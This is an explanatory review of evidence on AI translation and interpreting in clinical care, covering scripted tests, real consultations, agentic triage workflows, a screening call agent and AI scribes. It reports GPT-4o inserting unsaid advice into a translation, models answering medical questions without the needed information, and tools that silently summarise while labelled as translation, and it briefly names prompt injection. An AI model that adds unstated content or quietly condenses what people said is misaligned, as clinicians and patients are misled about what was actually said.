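Dropping "not" from "I did not take the insulin" reverses its meaning, but gives the same word error rate as dropping "the", one in six. Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues (2025) challenge the measure for this reason in *WER is Unaware*. They had clinicians compare what doctors and patients said with what speech recognition software wrote, and label the clinical impact of each difference.

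LingualAI next revises the transcript, using the earlier dialogue and a medical vocabulary that clinicians can add to. This step can correct a misspelt drug name or finish tidying a broken sentence, but it can also replace an unusual statement with a more likely one. The speaker could catch that change only by reading the revised text, and the listener would receive a sentence that made sense.

Translating speech brings problems that written instructions rarely have. In Geneva, the app missed questions that speakers marked only by their tone of voice, so "You don't have hypertension?" became a statement. It turned "one, two, three" into 123. It also had trouble with Maghrebi Arabic, and with a Spanish speaker who used the French "rendez-vous" for an appointment. Because the speaker cannot judge the translation, errors can go unnoticed unless they sound odd to the listener. A patient who hears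 that they don't have hypertension might nod without realizing that they were asked a question.

The synthetic voice also causes problems. LingualAI paused in the wrong places in a question about nasal rinses and read a reassuring remark about swelling in a mechanical rhythm. The listener hears this at once, but the clinician may never learn that the reassurance sounded cold.

Speakers also tend to overrate translations they cannot read. In *OUVIA* (Attanasio, Savoldi and colleagues, 2026), 174 people read out short requests in English about health or everyday matters. Four systems with publicly available models translated the recordings into written Portuguese. The speakers rated how usable each translation was from 1 to 5, then rated it again after learning which questions a Portuguese reader had answered wrongly. Average ratings fell from 4.06 to 3.87 among white Americans, from 3.68 to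 3.48 among Black Americans and from 3.76 to 3.35 among native speakers of Hindi.

On the second rating, the three groups gave 66%, 49% and 43% of translations a score of 4 or more, which counted as usable. The differences between language groups were not statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for the system, the topic and the first rating. But bilingual checkers, whose scores did not depend on the speakers' expectations, also rated translations of white Americans' speech about 14 points out of 100 higher than translations of Hindi speakers' speech. The speakers all read prepared text in a quiet place, so results would probably be worse in a busy clinic.

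### LingualAI and certified interpreters

In *Evaluating LingualAI*, Singh, Jaimes Garcia and colleagues (2026) compared their own university's app with certified medical interpreters. They wrote three English–Spanish scenarios for an ear, nose and throat clinic, with 18 lines for the clinician and 15 for the patient. Two pairs of native speakers recorded the lines, which LingualAI and two interpreters each interpreted into the other language. Nine bilingual clinicians then rated the anonymised recordings from 1 to 5 on 12 qualities.

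The app passed on a quality if it was non-inferior to the interpreters, the same kind of test that the Seattle researchers applied to written instructions. Here the margin was 0.30 points, so the upper confidence limit for how far the interpreters outscored the app had to be below 0.30.

| Quality | Interpreters | LingualAI | Interpreters' lead | Upper limit | Within margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
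| Terminology | 4.81 | 4.75 | 0.07 | 0.18 | Yes |
| Meaning | 4.82 | 4.70 | 0.13 | 0.23 | Yes |
| Completeness | 4.87 | 4.73 | 0.14 | 0.25 | Yes |
| Vocabulary | 4.85 | 4.67 | 0.18 | 0.32 | No |
| Grammar | 4.88 | 4.67 | 0.21 | 0.34 | No |
| Clarity | 4.88 | 4.36 | 0.50 | 0.72 | No |
| Clinical confidence | 4.82 | 4.22 | 0.61 | 0.84 | No |
| Fluency | 4.86 | 3.72 | 1.13 | 1.49 | No |

The app also failed on cultural appropriateness, pacing, intonation and overall quality. Singh and colleagues conclude that it keeps the core medical meaning and falls short mainly in delivery. The ratings support this, but clarity also affects whether patients understand. The raters were clinicians who knew the scenario, the order of the lines and who was speaking, so they could probably make out an unclear sentence that a worried patient would miss.

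Raters may have recognized the app's recordings by their synthetic voice. Singh and colleagues argue that this would have lowered the app's scores, so the results would understate how well it conveyed meaning.

The raters did not agree closely. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance, was 0.31 across all qualities. The clinicians had no practice round, and because the work was long and tiring, only eight of them rated the first scenario, seven the second and four the third. Alpha was probably also low because the clinicians rated generously, which left little variation in the scores. On nine of the 12 qualities, at least three quarters of the ratings were a 5.

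Each clinician rated both the app and the interpreters, so a strict clinician would have marked both down. For that reason, the disagreement between clinicians doesn't overturn the large differences in fluency and clarity, but it does weaken the results that passed only narrowly. When Singh and colleagues reran the test with a margin of 0.20, as in Seattle, and left out the scenario with only four raters, terminology still passed but meaning did not.

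As with written instructions, the averages could hide a dangerous error. If the app got one line completely wrong and scored 1 on it instead of 5, its average would drop by only 0.12 points (4 ÷ 33). Singh and colleagues report no such error, and most of the faults they found were in delivery, but the test could not rule out such an error in ordinary use.

The script removed much of what makes conversation hard. The actors spoke in complete sentences, one at a time, with no background noise. Nobody had to respond to a translation, so the study did not test how mistakes lead to further errors, such as when a clinician misunderstands an answer and asks the wrong next question, or how people correct them, such as when a confused patient asks for a repeat.

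Much of the interest in the app comes from its low cost. Singh and colleagues estimate that a ten-minute conversation costs 3 to 4 cents in computing, compared with $6.90 to $10.60 for an interpreter by phone or video.

### Speech from real consultations

In *Google Translate Voice App vs. Qualified Interpreters*, Feinberg, Lee-Laminack and colleagues (2026) took 14 passages of doctors speaking to patients, averaging 78.5 words, from recordings of outpatient visits. They kept every "um" and false start. In early 2026, a researcher read each passage into Google Translate on an iPhone, once for each of six languages. Trained interpreters worked from the original recordings. Professional translators put all the results back into English, and a clinician who did not know which came from the app and which from the interpreters judged whether the errors mattered clinically.

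| Language | Passages with a clinically significant error, of 14: app | Interpreter |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 2 | 0 |
| Vietnamese | 2 | 1 |
| Amharic | 4 | 3 |
| Arabic | 5 | 0 |
| Swahili | 7 | 0 |
| Burmese | 8 | 0 |

Overall, the app made clinically significant errors in 33.3% of passages and the interpreters in 4.8%. The app translated one instruction, "Every morning even if you don't have a headache," as "If you don't have a headache every morning." In another passage, the doctor explained autoimmune disease as the body attacking itself, and the app translated this as "self-prevention". A patient might ask what "self-prevention" meant, but the headache sentence is more dangerous because it sounds like a complete thought.

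The interpreters had taken four-week courses and none held national certification, so the app was not being compared with an elite group. Two researchers checked their agreement on 20 passages, then one looked for errors in the app's output and the other in the interpreters'. The clinician saw only what they flagged, so a stricter researcher on the app's side would have widened the gap. Some of the counts are also hard to reconcile. For Burmese, the paper lists eight clinically wrong passages but only four linguistically wrong ones, perhaps because the second figure leaves out partial errors. The difference between 28 errors and 4 is probably too large for these problems to explain fully, but the figures for single languages are rough.

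A Taiwanese study, *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT, Google Translate, and UD Talk for Chinese-to-Japanese Translation* (Chao, Huang and colleagues, 2026), found a better result for a newer kind of model. The researchers recorded 20 heart and lung consultations between December 2024 and November 2025. Doctor and patient both spoke Chinese, and the researchers translated the conversations into Japanese afterwards. They pasted typed transcripts into GPT-4o and Google Translate. For UD Talk, a Japanese captioning app, an assistant read the transcripts aloud.

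Eight medical interpreters scored three tools' translations of 40 utterances for accuracy, from 0 to 5. GPT-4o had a median score of 5, and the other two had a median of 2. A researcher had chosen the 40 utterances from 2,450 after seeing the translations, leaving out any that all three tools translated identically. The scores therefore show how the tools differ on selected utterances, but they are weak evidence of how often each would fail in a whole visit.

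UD Talk, which relies mainly on Google's technology for translation, had to recognise speech first, while Google Translate worked from text. Their Japanese was still identical in 87% of all utterances. Speech recognition evidently caused few problems with a single careful reader, and most of the poor quality came from the translation step. GPT-4o was therefore better at translating messy text, but the study did not test whether it would keep that advantage in a noisy room.

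One Chinese-to-Japanese example shows both the strength and the risk of the newer model, GPT-4o. A family member, after correcting a word mid-sentence, said that the patient's kidney index was very bad and that he really couldn't have any more injections. The Chinese word for "index" begins with the character for "finger", and Google Translate and UD Talk both produced a sentence about the kidney's index finger. GPT-4o correctly wrote that the kidney function results were bad, but it added that someone had told the family he couldn't have injections. This turned a relative's opinion into reported advice, possibly from a doctor. The paper's commentary praises the translation and doesn't mention the addition. A Japanese-speaking doctor would have noticed the index finger error but would have had no reason to question the added advice.

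Singh and colleagues also cite an earlier test, from February 2021, of three commercial apps, none of which proved suitable for two-way clinical conversation. The apps interpreted the doctor's side of the conversation much better than the patient's, which includes the description of symptoms. Raters found 62% to 84% of short phrases acceptable from English into Spanish or Mandarin, depending on the app and language, but only 36% to 41% from those languages into English. They accepted all of the professional interpreters' versions.

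LingualAI's ratings for terminology and meaning were close to the interpreters' both into and out of Spanish, so the imbalance may have shrunk for that language. But Feinberg and colleagues tested only speech interpreted from English, so their results for Swahili and Burmese don't show how well a doctor would understand a patient who speaks either language.

### Use with patients in Geneva

Hudelson and Chappuis studied live conversations in 60 ordinary primary care visits, in which 14 health professionals at Geneva University Hospitals used translation apps. The professionals avoided using the apps in visits where they expected a consent discussion or strong emotions. They soon stopped using one handheld device, which failed in all four visits where they tried it. In 52 visits they used the voice function of Microsoft Translator, with an interpreter waiting outside or available by phone.

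The professionals achieved their goals in 83% of those visits but were satisfied with the communication in only 54%. They reported that both sides understood each other in 28 of 34 visits with European languages, including Russian and Ukrainian, but in 6 of 18 visits with other languages, such as Arabic, Tamil and Turkish. The main complaint was that the app did not recognise or translate patients' speech properly.

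The clinicians' answers also suggest some overconfidence. They thought the next steps were clear to the patient in 44 visits but reported that both sides understood each other adequately in only 34. In at least ten visits, then, they believed the patient knew what to do even though at least one side had not understood the other well enough.

Hudelson observed 15 visits. Speakers checked their own words on the screen, then watched the listener's face while the phone played the translation. If the listener frowned or laughed, they realized something had gone wrong and usually rephrased. This worked for errors that sounded strange. Nobody checked the translations for accuracy, and Hudelson and Chappuis acknowledge that important misunderstandings may have gone unnoticed.

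In two of the 15 visits, the staff called in the interpreter. The two patients, one speaking Romanian and the other Turkish, could not read, so they could not have checked the transcript, the only safeguard the app gave a speaker. They were also visibly upset and had trouble remembering to tap the microphone and speak in short turns.

Delay is another obstacle in live use. LingualAI took an average of 9.7 seconds per message, which Singh and colleagues describe as within the usual pauses of conversation, but that seems optimistic. The Taiwanese consultations averaged 122.5 utterances, so a 9.7-second delay for each would add about 20 minutes. People using an app would probably speak in fewer, longer turns, but the software could then make more errors before anyone can react.

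### What an interpreter does besides translating

A trained interpreter who hears an unclear word can ask the speaker to repeat it. If a family member says something like "his finger, kidney index", the interpreter can ask which they mean. None of the apps in these studies asked for clarification. Each produced its best guess, and the listener had no way to tell which translations were doubtful.

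Interpreters also follow the whole conversation. They may notice that a patient is agreeing without understanding, or that an answer doesn't fit the question, and can stop both speakers to clear it up. Some misunderstandings are cultural, and correcting single words wouldn't resolve them. Feinberg and colleagues write that interpreters are trained to manage ambiguity and clear up misunderstandings. Several Geneva clinicians noticed this work only when they had to do it themselves. They found it tedious to plan every sentence for the app, because an interpreter would have understood a disorganized one.

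Human interpreters don't always do all this. Professionals in the 2005 California recordings also left things out, and the Amharic interpreter in the 2026 study made nearly as many clinically significant errors as the app. Software could also take on part of the role. Singh and colleagues intend LingualAI to monitor its own confidence and call in an interpreter when it is low or the topic is serious. The scripted test did not cover this feature, and a confidence score would help only if it were low when the app was wrong.

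### What patients prefer

Mass General Brigham's *Artificial Intelligence for Language Access in Surgical Care* (2026) describes how 23 Spanish-speaking surgical patients compared AI interpreting with a human interpreter by video. The patients watched a simulated postoperative conversation with each and were then interviewed.

Most participants did not want to use only AI or only a human interpreter for everything. They liked AI for routine or urgent exchanges because it was quick, convenient and private and let them speak to the clinician directly. For emotional, complicated or high-stakes conversations, they preferred a human interpreter, who they felt offered empathy and understood cultural nuance. They worried that AI would miss dialect and emotion. Their complaints about video interpreting included technical delays and doubts about whether the interpreter passed on the message faithfully.

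Of the 30 Geneva patients who answered, 23 said the app would be as good as an interpreter or better for intimate matters. Intimate matters are not always emotional, and privacy can be a reason to use the app even in a conversation where empathy is a reason to use an interpreter. A man with prostate problems said he would feel more at ease describing his symptoms through the app, presumably because no third person would be listening. Another patient thought the app could free her sister from relying on a controlling husband to translate.

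Both sets of answers should be read with some caution. The Boston patients watched a demonstration of machine interpreting and did not depend on it for their own care. In Geneva, clinicians were supposed to ask their own patients most of the questions but often forgot, perhaps more often after a difficult visit. Patients in both studies could judge whether a conversation felt easy, but not whether the translation was right.

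### Trials in hospitals

Monash Health, a large public health service in Melbourne, is developing and testing an interpreting tool with the AI company Heidi. Lagonsin (2026), in *Monash Health trials Heidi AI translation in hospitals*, reported the start of the trial on 5 June. According to Monash Health's *Partnering to develop and rollout world-leading AI language translation tool in hospitals*, the tool will initially cover ten common languages, in consultations and on the wards. Human interpreters will still handle complex care and sensitive conversations. The announcement puts the share of patients who speak a language other than English at home at 45%, though many will also speak English well. Monash Health does not appear to have published results by early December 2026.

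St James's Hospital in Dublin was still asking for quotations for a translation tool in July 2026. Mc Donagh (2026), in *St James's Hospital seeking tech solution after hiring interpreters 9,382 times*, reported from the procurement documents that most of the 9,382 interpreter bookings in 2025 were in person and lasted less than an hour. The hospital wanted the tool for urgent moments and for short appointments in which patients answer quick questions about their medical history. Its essential requirements were ease of use, quality of translation in a medical context and compliance with European data protection law.

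The hospital's mix of languages is favourable. Ukrainian, Russian, Romanian, Portuguese and Polish accounted for about 70% of the bookings, and the Geneva clinicians had better experiences with the first four, among others. The intended uses are less reassuring, because a short question can still be serious and speech recognition handles one-word answers badly, such as the reply to "Are you allergic to penicillin?"

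The Southern Health and Social Care Trust in Northern Ireland began with a handheld device that covers up to 108 languages. Its *Pocket translation device improving patient care* (2024) announced a pilot in two emergency departments and in GP practices, and Digital Health's *Translation tech for patients trialled in Northern Ireland* put the number of practices at 20 or more. The language count does not show how accurately the device translates each language. Google Translate offers Burmese, but more than half of its Burmese passages in the 2026 test contained a clinically significant error.

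No randomised trial of live machine interpreting in clinical care appears to have been published by early December 2026. Researchers have measured accuracy on scripts and recordings, and satisfaction in real visits, but not both in the same conversations. A hospital running a pilot could measure both by recording the visits, with patients' consent, and having interpreters check afterwards what each side heard.

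## Agents that translate, reply and route messages

A nurse who uses an interpreting app hears each translation before deciding what to do. In an agent-style workflow, the software translates a patient's message, then uses that translation to rate the message's urgency and draft a reply. By the time a staff member opens the case, several decisions may depend on an English text that nobody has checked against the original.

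### One message, step by step

Suppose a patient who takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, writes to a clinic through its patient portal: "Desde ayer tengo las heces negras y me mareo. No he dejado la warfarina. ¿Sigo tomándola?" ("Since yesterday my stools have been black and I feel dizzy. I haven't stopped the warfarin. Should I keep taking it?") Black stools can be a sign of internal bleeding, which warfarin makes more dangerous, so the patient needs urgent help. The table follows the message through the kind of chain Briva-Iglesias describes.

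| Step | What the software does | Kind of work | A possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the language | Identifies Spanish | Language | Labels a short message as Portuguese |
| Translate | Writes an English version | Language | Drops the "not" from "I have not stopped" |
| Judge urgency | Marks the message urgent or routine | Clinical | Treats it as a routine prescription question |
| Retrieve the medication record | Looks up current medicines | Partly clinical | Picks out iron tablets, which also blacken stools, and overlooks warfarin |
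| Draft a reply | Writes advice in English | Clinical | Reassures the patient |
| Translate back | Puts the reply into Spanish | Language | Turns "hold the warfarin" into "keep the warfarin" |
| Route | Sends the case to a nurse, doctor or pharmacy | Clinical | Puts it in the queue for repeat prescriptions |

Language work and clinical judgement sometimes overlap. "Me mareo" can mean that the patient feels dizzy or sick, and the translator's choice affects how urgent the message looks. Routing determines who reads the message and how soon, even though it seems administrative.

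If a clinician approves the English draft before it is translated back into Spanish, the patient receives a text that the clinician has never read. Drafts can be unsafe even when no translation is involved. *Agentic AI in medicine* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which LLM-drafted replies to patients occasionally contained content that could cause harm if nobody edited it. A clinician who edits an English reply to an English speaker at least sees the final wording.

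An LLM could skip the first translation and judge urgency directly from the Spanish. That would remove one source of error, but it would work better in some languages than others. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine*, tested 56 models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.0 Sonnet from 2025, on medical questions in 12 languages. Nearly all the models did markedly worse in Swahili, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu than in the questions' original language. For a Yoruba message, the choice is therefore between a doubtful translation and a model that reasons less well about the original. The software could rate urgency both ways and alert staff when the ratings differ.

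### Why good parts can make a poor whole

As in a machine interpreter, the steps' success rates multiply if the steps fail independently. If the first step preserves a critical fact, such as the black stools, with probability *p*₁, the second with *p*₂ and so on, the chance that the fact survives all *n* steps is

P(survives) = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ

If each of five steps keeps a fact of this kind 98% of the time, the whole workflow would keep it about 90% of the time (0.98⁵), losing it in about 96 of every 1,000 messages that contain one. To keep the fact in 99% of messages, each step would have to work about 99.8% of the time.

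Real steps rarely fail independently. A message full of misspellings or dialect may be hard for every step, so failures cluster in the same messages and more of the others come through intact. If all five steps fail on the same 2% of messages, 98% get through. The overall success rate is then higher, but the failures repeatedly affect the same patients, probably those whose language or spelling is furthest from the training data. If no two steps fail on the same message, 90% get through (1 − 5 × 0.02). The total therefore cannot fall below 90%, however the failures overlap, provided that each step works 98% of the time within the workflow.

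A developer might test an urgency classifier on messages from English-speaking patients, find it 98% accurate, and then connect it to a translation system that produces slightly odd English. The classifier may be less accurate on the translated messages, and no test of the separate parts would reveal the drop. Briva-Iglesias therefore argues that researchers should test whole workflows and track how information changes along the way.

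A later step can sometimes repair a translation error. If the translation drops the "not" from "I have not stopped the warfarin. Should I keep taking it?", the two sentences become inconsistent. A model that checks for inconsistencies could return to the Spanish or ask the patient. It could also use the medication record to correct a garbled drug name.

But a model may also remove the contradiction by changing the question to "Should I start taking it again?" The English now makes sense, and a reply of yes would tell a bleeding patient to take warfarin. Fan and colleagues describe research in which language models often elaborated on invented details in clinical cases instead of challenging them. A later step may well accept a false statement from an earlier one in the same way.

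Errors can also grow from an omission, even if no step adds a false statement. If the translation leaves out the patient's mention of black stools, only a question about a prescription remains. The urgency step then marks the message routine, and the routing step puts it in a queue that staff read the next day.

Checking only the final result can hide these problems. A message might reach the right nurse because the software misread "dizzy" as "fainted", and a test that scored only the destination would count this as a success. Fan and colleagues recommend deliberately introducing faults. For a translation workflow, testers could remove "not" from a hundred translated messages and count how many of these errors the later steps catch, repair or make worse.

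### How a translation tool takes on other jobs

A hospital might introduce an LLM to translate portal messages in full. Staff find the long ones tiring, so someone changes the instructions to ask for a concise English version. Further changes make the tool put the main complaint first and label each message's urgency. The same model can do all these jobs with a few more words in its instructions, so nobody has installed new software, and the heading on the screen is still "Translation".

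Briva-Iglesias calls this silent task expansion. It is risky because a summary, like a plain-language version, has to leave things out. Suppose the warfarin patient had written three paragraphs about a delayed prescription and mentioned the black stools in the last line. "Patient asks about warfarin prescription" would be a fair summary of most of the message. A nurse who mistook it for a translation would have no reason to look for a missing symptom.

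A model can also go beyond translating when nobody has changed its instructions. In the Taiwanese study of consultations, for example, GPT-4o turned a relative's opinion about injections into reported advice. Fan and colleagues note that companies may change their models without notice, so a tool that once translated every sentence could later start to condense what people say.

### Limits on what an agent can do

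One limit is to give each component only the access it needs, which Fan and colleagues call least-privilege permissions. The translation component could read the message and write a translation, but it could not set the urgency label, open the medication record or send a reply. This also reduces the damage from prompt injection, in which the model treats text in a message or document as an instruction. Permissions do not control wording, however, so a translation component with no access to the urgency label could still move a symptom to the end of the text or leave it out.

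A second safeguard is to show staff the intermediate outputs. Staff would see the original message, the full translation, any summary under its own heading, and the entries that the software took from the record. Briva-Iglesias suggests making these outputs editable. A correction would then have to rerun the later steps. Otherwise a nurse could change "have stopped" to "have not stopped" and still see an urgency label based on the wrong version. A nurse who reads no Spanish cannot check the translation this way, but an interpreter can. Stored outputs also help to trace an error afterwards.

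At a mandatory hand-off, the workflow must stop until a person acts. Adams, Acosta and Rajpurkar (2025), in *How generative AI voice agents will transform medicine*, recommend automatic escalation to a clinician whenever a case may be life-threatening or the agent is uncertain. But this trigger depends on the earlier steps. If the translation omits the patient's mention of black stools, the English text gives the agent no reason to escalate.

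A separate check on the original message would avoid that dependence. Before translation, simple software could search the Spanish text for listed danger phrases such as "heces negras" (black stools) and alert a nurse directly. If the translation lost 2% of such phrases and the search caught 80% of those, 0.4% of the phrases would get past both. The search would miss misspellings and unusual descriptions, and someone who knows Spanish would have to write the list.

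It is hard to make models refuse when they are uncertain. Fan and colleagues cite a test in which models answered medical questions even when they lacked the necessary information. A refusal rule also needs accurate confidence scores, so that about 90% of translations scored at 90% are correct. Each step must also pass its score to the next. A translation step may give a sentence a score of only 60%, but if it passes on the English text without that score, the urgency step may classify the message as routine with a score of 95%. The workflow should stop at the first low score, because the final score doesn't measure whether the translation is correct.

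All these limits create work for people. *Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work* (Mache, Klimaschewski and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 25 doctors and nurses in Germany, held between November 2025 and February 2026. The interviewees expected agents to cut routine administration but to add the work of monitoring, checking and handling exceptions. One of the study's themes was "delegating action without delegating responsibility". The interviews were about agents in general and mostly recorded expectations, so they do not measure workload. But remaining responsible for an agent's actions would be harder across a language barrier, where a clinician may have to answer for a Spanish reply that they cannot read.

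### Whether AI can review AI translation

Some workflows add a second AI component to check the first. Yang and colleagues built one and used it to translate medical examination questions and research texts for training and testing models. Software first picks out the medical terms and looks them up in a dictionary of about 350,000 translation pairs. An LLM receives the source text with the dictionary entries and writes a first translation. A reviewing agent, instructed to check numbers, units, additions and omissions, then compares the translation with the source and lists problems. A revising agent rewrites the translation using the reviewer's suggestions. The translator was Claude 3.5 Sonnet at first and Claude 4.0 Sonnet later, both older than the models available in December 2026.

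At least two medical experts per language rated 300 of the finished translations from 1 to 5. Average accuracy was 4.93 in French, 4.41 in Swahili and 3.74 in Yoruba, where a 3 means errors could cause partial misunderstanding. The Yoruba figure is uncertain because the two experts agreed on a translation's broad band (low, middle or high) only 53% of the time. Yoruba scored much higher on completeness, at 4.85, so the workflow evidently kept most of the content but often expressed it inaccurately.

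These ratings describe the end product, so they do not show how much the review contributed. A simple calculation shows what its value depends on. Let *p* be the share of first translations that are correct, *d* the share of wrong ones that the review puts right, and *s* the share of correct ones that it spoils. Afterwards, the share of correct translations is

*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)*d*

Suppose 95% of first translations are correct and the review introduces errors into 1% of those. If it also fixes 60% of the wrong ones, the share of correct translations rises to about 97%. If it fixes only 20%, the share stays at about 95%, and if it fixes fewer than 19%, the share falls.

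The value of *d* depends largely on whether the reviewer has a different source of knowledge from the translator. If one model does both jobs, it may misinterpret "hold the warfarin" the same way twice. It could still catch slips, such as a wrong number or a skipped sentence, because comparing two texts is a different task from writing one. But it is less likely to catch an error caused by misinterpreting a word. A model from another company would be more independent, though both were probably trained on much of the same text. It might also help to have the second model translate the source without seeing the first version, which could influence its output.

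Fan and colleagues similarly argue that the value of groups of agents in general depends on whether their exchanges produce new evidence or merely repeat what the model has already produced. Benchmarks do not show that such groups consistently beat a strong single model. Several agents can also agree on something that none of them has evidence for.

The dictionary in Yang and colleagues' workflow brings in outside evidence, but it covers only eight languages, not including Swahili or Yoruba. It is therefore unavailable in languages where the model probably needs it most. The missing dictionary can't fully explain the poor Yoruba result, because Swahili also lacked one and did much better. Even in Spanish, the software looks up only medical terms, so it would find "warfarin" but probably not the everyday word "hold".

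### A telephone agent for bowel-cancer screening

Evidence from real patients comes mainly from simpler agents with one narrow job. *Using a Multilingual AI Care Agent to Reduce Disparities* (Bhimani, Baker and colleagues, 2025) analysed calls that an AI agent named Ana made for WellSpan Health, a health system in Pennsylvania and Maryland, between 16 and 24 September 2024. Ana ran on Polaris 3.0, a system of several models that work together. Ana phoned people who were due for bowel-cancer screening and had no active online account with the health system. Speaking Spanish or English, it explained a home test for hidden blood in the stool, answered questions and offered to send a kit.

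The study covered 1,878 patients. Of the 517 Spanish speakers, 94 (18.2%) asked for a kit, compared with 97 (7.1%) of the 1,361 English speakers. Calls to Spanish speakers also connected more often (69.6% against 53.0%) and lasted longer on average (6.05 minutes against 4.03). The higher connection rate explains part of the gap in requests, but among patients reached, roughly 26% of Spanish speakers and 13% of English speakers requested a kit.

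The results show that many Spanish speakers will talk to such an agent and accept its offer, but not that the agent did better than a person would have, because every patient in the study was on the AI's call list. A bilingual member of staff might have had more or less success. Comparing the Spanish speakers with the English speakers does not settle this, because some English speakers may have declined screening many times before, while some Spanish speakers may never have had an offer in their own language.

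Bhimani and colleagues used a statistical model to adjust for differences between the groups in age, sex, location and length of call. Spanish speakers still had about twice the odds of asking for a kit (odds ratio 2.01, 95% confidence interval 1.34 to 3.02). Adjusting for call length is a problem, though, because agreeing to a kit probably makes the call longer, as the agent then has to arrange delivery. The model also failed a standard test of fit, meaning its predicted chances did not match the observed ones well. The researchers had no data on income, health or earlier contact with the health system, so the model could not account for them.

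The researchers had no data on completed tests. This is the study's most important gap, because a kit can detect cancer only if the patient uses it. The paper's title mentions reducing disparities and higher adoption of the test, but the study measured only requests for kits. It also did not report how accurately Ana understood or explained anything in Spanish. A request can depend on a single "sí", which speech recognition sometimes mishears.

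The authors also had an interest in the outcome, since their affiliations include Hippocratic AI, which makes the agent, and WellSpan Health, which used it. The agent's platform collected the data. These ties are a reason to want an independent trial with a human-caller group and a record of completed tests, though they do not make the counts wrong. Adams and colleagues nevertheless cite the study as a sign that voice agents can reduce disparities.

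Adams and colleagues also cite a larger safety evaluation, again with Bhimani as lead author. Clinicians reviewed more than 307,000 simulated conversations and judged over 99% of the medical advice accurate, with no potentially severe harm. If each conversation contained one piece of advice, nearly 3,000 could still have included inaccurate advice. Simulated patients may also be easier to understand than a sick person on a poor phone line.

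### Follow-up calls in Turkish

In a British project, developers are limiting the role of an agent that asks about symptoms. Dora, made by the company Ufonia, phones patients a few weeks after routine cataract surgery and asks about redness, pain, vision problems, flashing lights and floaters (specks that drift across the field of vision). The English version follows a rule-based dialogue. In a planned trial in ten languages at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, an LLM will conduct the conversation. Fixed rules will still turn the answers into a "Pass" or "Fail", and a clinician will review the report and decide what happens next.

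Fixed rules prevent the LLM from applying its own standard of urgency, and the same recorded answers always give the same result. The rules do not protect against a wrong answer in the record, such as "no pain" when the patient reported pain. The LLM will also answer patients' questions during the call. A clinician who reads the report can correct bad advice only after the patient has heard it.

Sevgi, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Voice AI for Postoperative Cataract Follow-Up in Turkish Speaking Patients*, asked seven Turkish speakers what they would want from such a call. In May 2025 they listened to a recording of Dora talking in Turkish with a volunteer, and learned only afterwards that the caller was an AI. The group accepted the idea for routine checks, provided the hospital warned them beforehand and the call included proof that it was genuine, such as their hospital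 number. One participant said they normally hang up on machines that speak English.

They gave reasons from experience, describing interpreters who arrived late or left out important details and adult children who were tired of helping. Some, like some patients in Geneva, wanted to discuss their health without a relative or interpreter listening. One participant could not read or write, so a telephone call would suit them better than a portal message. Another found the recorded voice too fast. Speed could cause errors as well as discomfort, because voice agents often misjudge when a person has finished speaking, according to Adams and colleagues, and may interrupt a patient who is looking for a word.

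This was a consultation about design and did not test accuracy or safety. All seven participants came through a community charity, so more isolated patients may have different needs. At least one author is affiliated with Ufonia. Sevgi and colleagues cite a study in which Dora's English calls were about as accurate and safe as follow-up by ophthalmologists. That result may not hold for the new version, which changes both the language and the software that conducts the conversation. The trial will measure clinical safety, but it had not yet taken place when the consultation was published in July 2026.

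### How mature the evidence is

Fan and colleagues reviewed the wider field of medical AI systems that carry out a task in several steps, for example by planning, using tools or revising their own work. They provisionally included 557 studies published between January 2022 and 23 July 2026. Most of the evidence came from public benchmarks, simulations, old patient records and small panels of experts. Tests in working clinics were uncommon. Researchers usually measured whether the final answer was right and paid less attention to whether the system chose suitable tools, recovered from errors or stopped at the right point.

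The set is broad, since the team excluded only 108 of the 665 reports assessed for eligibility. The team also could not individually screen 445 records from one database. These limitations affect the exact number of studies more than the overall picture, which agrees with earlier reviews. Fan and colleagues also cite a review of 519 evaluations of LLMs in health care, of which 5% used data from real patient care and 1.2% examined calibration and uncertainty. Few researchers have therefore tested the confidence scores that any rule about refusing or escalating would depend on.

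Fan and colleagues' review lists seven kinds of application, including image interpretation, diagnosis and drug safety, but has no separate category for translation. Briva-Iglesias, who looked specifically at multilingual care, found more writing about the potential of agents than about their use with patients. The strongest evidence about their use with patients still comes from agents like Ana, which speak directly to the patient and do one job. For a workflow that translates a symptom, ranks it and writes back, hospitals have to rely mainly on tests of the separate steps, which cannot show how often the whole workflow would lose a symptom such as black stools.

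## AI-written notes and tracing an error to its source

The warfarin patient's message stays in the portal in Spanish, where an interpreter can reread it. But after a spoken visit, the clinical note is often the only lasting record, and an ambient scribe may have drafted it from a recording that the hospital has since deleted. The next clinician reads an English account of a conversation that took place partly in another language, usually with no sign of where the note differs from what was said.

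### Two versions of every statement

An AI scribe transcribes the conversation, labels who said what, and passes the labelled transcript to a language model, which writes the note. Kuhn (2026), in *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*, points out that labelling speakers is a weak point even when everyone speaks the same language. A clinician's question can end up in the note as the patient's statement, or a relative's illness as the patient's own.

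Errors in an AI-written note are harder to trace when the visit was interpreted. If the patient speaks Spanish and the clinician speaks English, the interpreter repeats what each says in the other language, so the recording holds two versions of nearly everything. Interpreters also normally speak in the first person. When an interpreter says "I have a cough," the statement is about the patient, but an AI scribe that sorts speech by voice alone could attribute it to the wrong person.

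The note usually records only one version of each fact, either the original speaker's or the interpreter's. When they differ, the better choice depends on who was speaking. The patient's own words are the best evidence of the symptoms. The clinician's own words are the best evidence of the advice given, but only the interpreter's version shows what advice the patient heard. An AI scribe that always used the original speaker's words would record the symptoms and the plan correctly but omit any sign that the patient was told something different, while one that always used the interpreter's words would copy the interpreter's mistakes about the symptoms.

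Scribes also differ in how much of the second language they can use. A scribe that recognises only English has to rely on the interpreter's version of what the patient said. *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients* reports a study, run from December 2024 to May 2025, of Note Buddy, a scribe that Singapore General Hospital built. Note Buddy labels the speaker and language of each word and gives the mixed-language transcript to GPT-4o without translating it first, so the patient's own words are still available when the model writes the note.

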